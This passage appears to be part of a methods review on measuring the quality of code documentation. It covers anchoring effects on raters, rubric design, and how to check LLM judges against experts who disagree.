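A good rubric can still give misleading results if the instructions suggest an answer. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested this on 206 students and 50 professionals, including six researchers. The participants rated a piece of Java code from 1 (very easy to understand) to 10 (very hard). Beforehand, some read that an expert system had rated the code 3 and others that it had rated the code 8, though no such system existed, and the rest read nothing about a rating.

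Each participant saw either an easy or a hard piece of code. These are the average ratings, combining students and professionals:

| | Told 3 | Told nothing | Told 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard code | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Easy code | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The false rating had a statistically significant effect overall. The effect was clear for the hard code, where the two hints produced ratings 1.5 points apart, but less clear for the easy code, which people rated hardest when they had no hint. Wyrich and colleagues conclude that the hint affected students and professionals equally, but only two professionals saw the easy code after being told 8, so the study could easily have missed a difference. They also describe an earlier experiment with 43 students, in which a made-up score next to the code had a large effect on ratings but did not affect how well the students understood the code.

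These experiments used code, but documentation studies give raters many similar hints. Raters might learn, for example, that the comments come from the newest model, or see an LLM judge's score before giving their own.

Hints can also make raters look more reliable. Suppose all the comments in a set are equally good, and each rater's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly as they did in the experiment. Half of the comments come with a high hint, which raises scores by 0.75 points, and half with a low hint, which lowers them by the same amount. One rater's reliability would then be 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 2²) = 0.12, and a panel of five would have a reliability of about 0.41. The panel's figure is higher than any of MITRE's figures for assembly, even though the hints would be the only reason these raters agreed.

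Researchers should therefore give every rater the same written instructions, hide other scores until the rater has finished, and use practice examples that cover the whole scale. If all the examples are good comments, raters may expect the rest to be good too.

### Rewriting a question about usefulness

Suppose a study asks, "How useful is this comment, from 1 to 5?" To make this answerable, the organisers first need to choose a reader and a task. For `trim_log`, they might choose a Python programmer who has never seen the function and must decide whether to run it on a log that a server is still writing to. They can then replace the single score with four questions and try them on three comments:

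- A: "Trims the log."
- B: "Keeps only the last max_lines lines of the file, overwriting it in place, and returns how many lines it removed."
- C: "Non-atomic read-modify-write; concurrent appends may be lost."

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the comment contain anything the reader couldn't tell from the function's name and parameters? If so, quote it. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the reader tell from the comment which lines the function removes? | No | Yes | No |
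| Does the comment state whether it is safe to run the function while the server is writing? | No | No | Yes |
| Which terms, if any, might the reader have to look up? | None | None | "Non-atomic", "concurrent appends" |

On the original scale, one expert might give C a 5 for its warning and another a 2 for its jargon. With the new questions, both can record the warning and the jargon, and readers can see that the best comment would combine B and C. Adding the answers into a total would lose this information again, because a missing safety warning is much more serious than an unfamiliar term.

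Raters have to find evidence before they answer the first question because it requires a quotation. They should also be able to answer "can't tell", or some will guess. The last question still requires experts to imagine what another programmer knows. If the experts' answers differ, it would be better to show the comment to a few programmers from the intended audience and ask them what it means.

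These questions suit only one task. A study that covers several needs questions about each, and should report the answers separately.

### Agreement on something trivial

One objection is that the easiest way to raise agreement is to ask about something that doesn't matter. Experts will agree almost perfectly, for example, on whether a comment begins with a capital letter. In the PDSQI-9 results, reliability was highest for citations, which are easy to check, and much lower for usefulness.

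Asking raters about the right thing can matter more than asking a precise question. Under Spearman's attenuation formula, unreliability in the scores multiplies a correlation by the square root of their reliability, but asking about the wrong thing can weaken the correlation much more.

Suppose a vague usefulness scale measures exactly the right quality but has a panel reliability of only 0.40. Its scores then correlate with real usefulness at √0.40 = 0.63. Suppose researchers replace it with a question about whether the comment mentions every parameter, and reliability rises to 0.95. If the true answers to that question correlate with usefulness at only 0.3, the new scores correlate with it at 0.3 × √0.95 = 0.29, less than half the original correlation.

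Researchers can check for this by deliberately altering comments. They might take a good comment on `trim_log` and change "oldest" to "newest" in one copy, remove the warning about lost lines in another, and only reword a third. Raters using a good rubric should score the first two copies lower than the original and the third the same. This is a harder test than the one for PDSQI-9, in which the best and worst summaries differed in many ways.

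Another check is to find pairs of comments with identical scores and ask experts which one they prefer. If the experts keep choosing the same one, the rubric is missing something they care about, and their reasons may show what to add. Researchers could also give the rubric's questions to people who can't program. If these people agree with the experts on nearly every answer, the questions don't require expertise. That may be fine for matching a comment against a list of facts, but it would be a bad sign for a question about whether the comment is true.

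The most demanding check is a performance test of whether newcomers who read C make better decisions about running `trim_log` on a live log than those who read A. If they don't, the experts' agreement that C contains the necessary warning has little practical value.

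## Checking LLM judges against experts who disagree

Expert ratings are expensive even with better rubrics and training, so researchers who want to score thousands of documents often prompt an LLM to judge them and check its scores against expert ratings of a small sample. If the experts disagree, it isn't obvious what the LLM's scores should be compared with.

### A judge for 9,000 documents

For *The Code of Theseus*, three LLMs each wrote a statement of intent, a requirements document and an architecture document for each of 1,000 projects. That made 9,000 documents, too many for project contributors to rate, so GPT-6 Luna scored every document three times. The researchers told it to look for defects before scoring. One major defect normally limited a score to 3 out of 5, and several minor ones limited it to 4.

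The judge gave the documents by Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS average scores of 3.48, 3.02 and 2.84. Its scores had an ICC of 0.86 for a single run and 0.95 for the average of three, which shows only that the model mostly repeated its own judgements. No person rated any of the documents, and the researchers call the judge's ratings uncalibrated, use them only for comparisons and don't claim that they are ground truth.

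A contributor would also have had information that the judge lacked. The judge was given the same condensed record of each project as the models that wrote the documents. This record contained files such as the README and a map of which parts depend on which, but not the full code. If a README describes a feature that somebody removed last year, the writing model may document it, and the judge will rate the claim as well supported. The judge may also have marked down true claims that it couldn't confirm.

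LLM judges may favor long texts and texts from their own vendor. The researchers point out that neither bias explains this judge's ranking, because it placed the most concise writer first and OpenAI's GPT-OSS last. But their rebuilding experiment doesn't clearly support the ranking. Adding Qwen's requirements and architecture documents brought the rebuilt module structure 0.12 closer to the original, compared with 0.08 for Gemma's, although the judge had scored Qwen's documents lower. The difference between the two gains was not significant, and the coding agent was a Qwen model.

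### What agreement with an average means

An LLM judge is easy to check when human annotators agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the correlations between pairs of nine annotators averaged 0.967, so a judge whose scores differ from theirs is probably wrong.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had a much less consistent panel. Sixteen managers scored ten LLM-written business recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the rank correlations between pairs of managers averaged 0.158. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average scores. The researchers conclude that the judge matches collective opinion more consistently than any one manager matches another. That is too strong, because one pair of managers had a correlation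 of 0.88. The comparison also favors the judge, because it was compared with an average while the managers were compared with each other.

To see how much an average helps, suppose a seventeenth manager joins who is exactly as reliable as the others. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 16 managers has a reliability of 0.75. The newcomer's expected correlation with that average is

√(reliability of one manager × reliability of the average) = √(0.158 × 0.75) = 0.34

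The newcomer agrees with the panel more than twice as well as the managers agree with one another, even though the newcomer is no better than they are.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One manager with another | 0.16 (observed) |
| A typical manager with the average of the others | 0.34 (expected) |
| The judge with the average of all 16 | 0.72 (observed) |
| A perfect predictor of the managers' common view with the average of all 16 | 0.87 (expected) |

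Averaging therefore explains only part of the judge's advantage. The judge probably predicted the managers' consensus better than a typical manager would. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the 40 scores per rater concern only ten recommendations and the managers clearly weren't equally reliable. A judge that predicts a consensus well will also repeat any mistake the managers share.

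In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained experts scored 60 LLM replies to people in distress. On how far a reply endorsed the user's own view of events, the experts' weighted kappa with each other was 0.40, while two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The researchers warn that these figures don't show that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging reduces individual variation. On how well a reply soothed the user, the experts reached 0.80 with each other, and the judges reached 0.67 and 0.72 with the experts' average. An equally reliable third expert should have reached about 0.84 with that average, so the judges fell short on the quality the experts agreed about most.

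A fairer test compares the judge and each rater with the average of the other raters' ratings. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 raters in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*. For 29 of them, a GPT-5 judge correlated more strongly with the others' average than the rater did.

*DeepSurvey* (2026) describes another test, in which the judge replaces one expert on the panel and the researchers recalculate the agreement. They also try a judge that scores at random. This is important because only four of the ten pairs of raters on a panel of five include the replacement, so even a useless judge leaves agreement within the other six pairs unchanged.

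Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. Claude's scores averaged 3.53 and the managers' averaged 4.58. Claude's score was within one point of the managers' average in 57.5% of cases, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues call acceptable. A judge that gave every recommendation a 4 would have done better, because it would be within one point whenever the managers' average was at least 3. With an overall average of 4.58, that must be true in at least 80% of cases. Claude's scores may be good enough for comparing recommendations, but not for telling whether managers would consider a recommendation good.

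Like panels of people, LLM judges can be better at comparing models than at judging single texts. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between human and LLM scores for single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but agreement was substantially higher for scores averaged by model.

### LLM judges of documentation

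Crupi and colleagues had five LLMs judge the same code summaries as their human judges. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a Krippendorff's alpha for content adequacy of 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python against the median of three people's scores. The people reached 0.81 and 0.69 with one another. Another equally consistent person should have reached roughly 0.87 and 0.77 with the median, so GPT-4 Turbo was further behind than the raw figures suggest. The CodeLlama judges were useless, and two of them gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for content adequacy.

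GPT-4 Turbo still ranked the six sources of Java summaries in the same order as people did, except that it reversed the bottom two. But it overrated the weakest summaries most, so the gap between the best and worst sources was 1.30 points in its ratings, compared with 1.80 in people's. When it judged Java code instead of summaries, it accepted half of the incorrect functions. A judge with that weakness may also accept a comment that describes what the code should do rather than what it does.

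Han, Song and colleagues, who took their documentation criteria from published standards, checked their LLM judge on 45 functions from three Python projects. Each function had one description from their tool, CodeDoc, and one from an older tool, RepoAgent. Three graduate students with at least two years of Python experience scored both descriptions on eight of the ISO criteria, without knowing which tool wrote each one.

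| | RepoAgent | CodeDoc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.09 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.24 | 3.79 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.11 | 3.63 | 0.52 |

The students' ratings had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.51, and GPT-5 mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the students' average rating. These figures don't show that the judge was more reliable than a student. Kappa penalizes small differences much more than a rank correlation does, and only the judge was compared with an average. If the 0.72 was calculated on both tools' descriptions together, some of it reflects the gap between the tools rather than the judge's ability to rank descriptions by the same tool.

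The close match between the differences is better evidence that the judge can compare the two tools on these criteria. But the criteria may favor CodeDoc. GPT-5 mini wrote CodeDoc's descriptions with the criteria in its prompt, revised them using a judge's feedback on the same criteria, and then scored them. The researchers argue that any resulting inflation affects all the tools equally, but RepoAgent never received the criteria. Removing the criteria from CodeDoc's prompt lowered its score by 0.40 points, more than the 0.28 it lost without information about related code. The students' ratings can't show whether the criteria are fair, because the students used the same ones. A better check would be to ask them which description they prefer, without giving them a rubric.

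In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) used no human raters, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Eight LLMs from four families documented one medical physics library, and four LLMs from the same families scored the results on nine qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.68 out of 5, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 2.70. They say high agreement between the judges confirms the method's reliability, but they report no agreement coefficient. Their results table averages the four judges' scores, so readers can't check whether the Gemini judge favored Gemini's documentation.

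Agreement between the judges would not reveal problems in how the researchers combined the scores. Their formula treats a high hallucination score as bad, but in their discussion they praise Gemini 2.5 Pro for scoring 3.52 and criticise GPT-4.1 nano for scoring 1.23. If a higher score does mean fewer hallucinations, the formula rewards models for making things up. The formula also multiplies each result by a factor based on average section length. With the same scores from the judges, a document could get 4.84 with 150 words per section and 3.88 with 350.

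### When judges share mistakes

Averaging several judges helps most when their mistakes are independent. LLMs are often trained on similar data, and in these studies they also receive the same rubric and evidence, so they may make the same mistakes. If all the judges overrate confident prose, adding another that does the same won't correct the error.

Suppose true quality and the errors that all judges share each have a variance of 1, and each judge's own errors have a variance of 0.5. The correlation between two judges is then (1 + 1) ÷ 2.5 = 0.80. The average of four judges' scores has an apparent reliability of 0.94, but its correlation with true quality is only 0.69. Even with an unlimited number of judges, that correlation could not exceed 0.71. The reliability coefficient is misleading here because it treats the shared errors as real differences in quality.

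LLM judges tend to agree more with one another than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual models, the average correlation was about 0.83 between LLM judges and 0.65 between a judge and a person. Shared mistakes among the judges could explain this gap, but so could noise in individual people's scores, which would lower the correlation between a judge and a person.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a shared tendency. All four of its LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so a vote among the judges would probably be lenient too. But the kappa between the clinicians was only 0.47, so the stricter one wasn't necessarily right. The paper's author was the third human rater and agreed with one clinician on 47 of 50 responses, so a majority vote among the three would nearly always have matched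 the author's rating. The paper sensibly uses the two clinicians as the main standard instead.

### A blind comparison of people and models

People can share mistakes as well, especially if they trained together. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM labels without treating either as the standard. Three trained people and five LLMs assigned labels from a list of 72 to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. Agreement was the number of labels two sources both gave a message, divided by the number that either gave it. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and LLMs, which would usually be taken to mean that the LLMs did worse.

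An education researcher who had not taken part in the labelling then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When comparing human labels with LLM labels, the researcher preferred one set in 515 cases, choosing the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the LLM set 250 times (48.5%), which is not a significant difference. This near tie depends on which models took part, since Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people but Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 37.3%.

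The preferences also varied by label. The table shows how often the verifier sided with a source that had used a label when the other source had not:

| Label | LLM used it | Person used it |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| Generating summative assessments | 21% | 75% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support at several levels) | 27% | 86% |

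Human annotators agreed fairly well about language arts skills (0.48), yet the verifier usually marked their use of the label as wrongly applied or wrongly omitted. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues suggest that the annotators shared an overly cautious interpretation. This is plausible because the annotators had calibrated their labelling together over three rounds.

The study shows that agreement and an independent expert's preference can lead to different conclusions, but it doesn't show that the LLMs were right. It had only one verifier, and another expert might have sided with the people. The verifier also chose between whole sets of labels, so a label could get credit because of another label in the same set. Half of the labels had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

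A similar test would suit documentation. Experts and LLMs could each list the errors in a comment, and a new expert could compare the lists without knowing their sources. Wherever possible, the new expert should run the code rather than rely on preference.

### Dividing the work

Judges and experts can share the work in several ways, each of which can bias the results.

| Arrangement | Likely bias | Safeguard |
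|---|---|---|
| The judge screens all comments and experts verify those it flags | Errors that the judge misses never reach an expert | Experts also check a random sample of the comments that passed |
| The judge proposes specific errors and experts confirm them | Experts accept plausible but wrong objections | Organisers mix in objections they know to be wrong |
| The judge scores everything and experts rate a sample | The judge is more lenient towards some models than others | Experts rate a random sample from each model |

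Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are false. The judge flags 70 of them, along with 45 true comments. If experts check only the 115 flagged comments and make no mistakes, they will find 70 errors and report an error rate of 7% instead of 10%. Checking 100 of the 885 comments that passed would probably turn up three or four more errors. If they found three, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors would run from about 5 to 75, so a precise estimate requires a much larger sample.

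Researchers could instead send experts the comments about which the judge is least confident, but this works only if people agree more often with the labels the judge is more confident about. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues found that people agreed with 17% of Claude Opus's labels in its lowest confidence range and 83% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was nearly uninformative between 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off there would have sent all its labels to people.

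Experts who see the judge's explanation of why a comment is false can be persuaded even when it's wrong, and a false hint about a score has shifted programmers' ratings of code. If the experts in the example accepted 40% of the 45 wrong objections, they would report 88 errors. That is closer to the actual total of 100 than 70 is, but 18 of the 88 comments reported as errors would be true. Recording their own verdicts before seeing the judge's can reduce this influence, but it loses much of the time saved.

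If experts rate a sample, researchers can use it to correct the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average for all comments + (experts' average − judge's average) on the sample

They should do this separately for each model. GPT-4 Turbo overrated the content adequacy of CodeLlama 7B's Java summaries by 0.63 points but overrated its own by only 0.13. Subtracting its average error across all six sources would leave CodeLlama 7B's score about a third of a point too high and GPT-4 Turbo's about a sixth of a point too low, so the gap between them would still be off by half a point.

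The correction also carries the experts' severity into the corrected averages. If two harsh experts rate the sample, those averages will be too low for every model, no matter how many comments the judge has scored.
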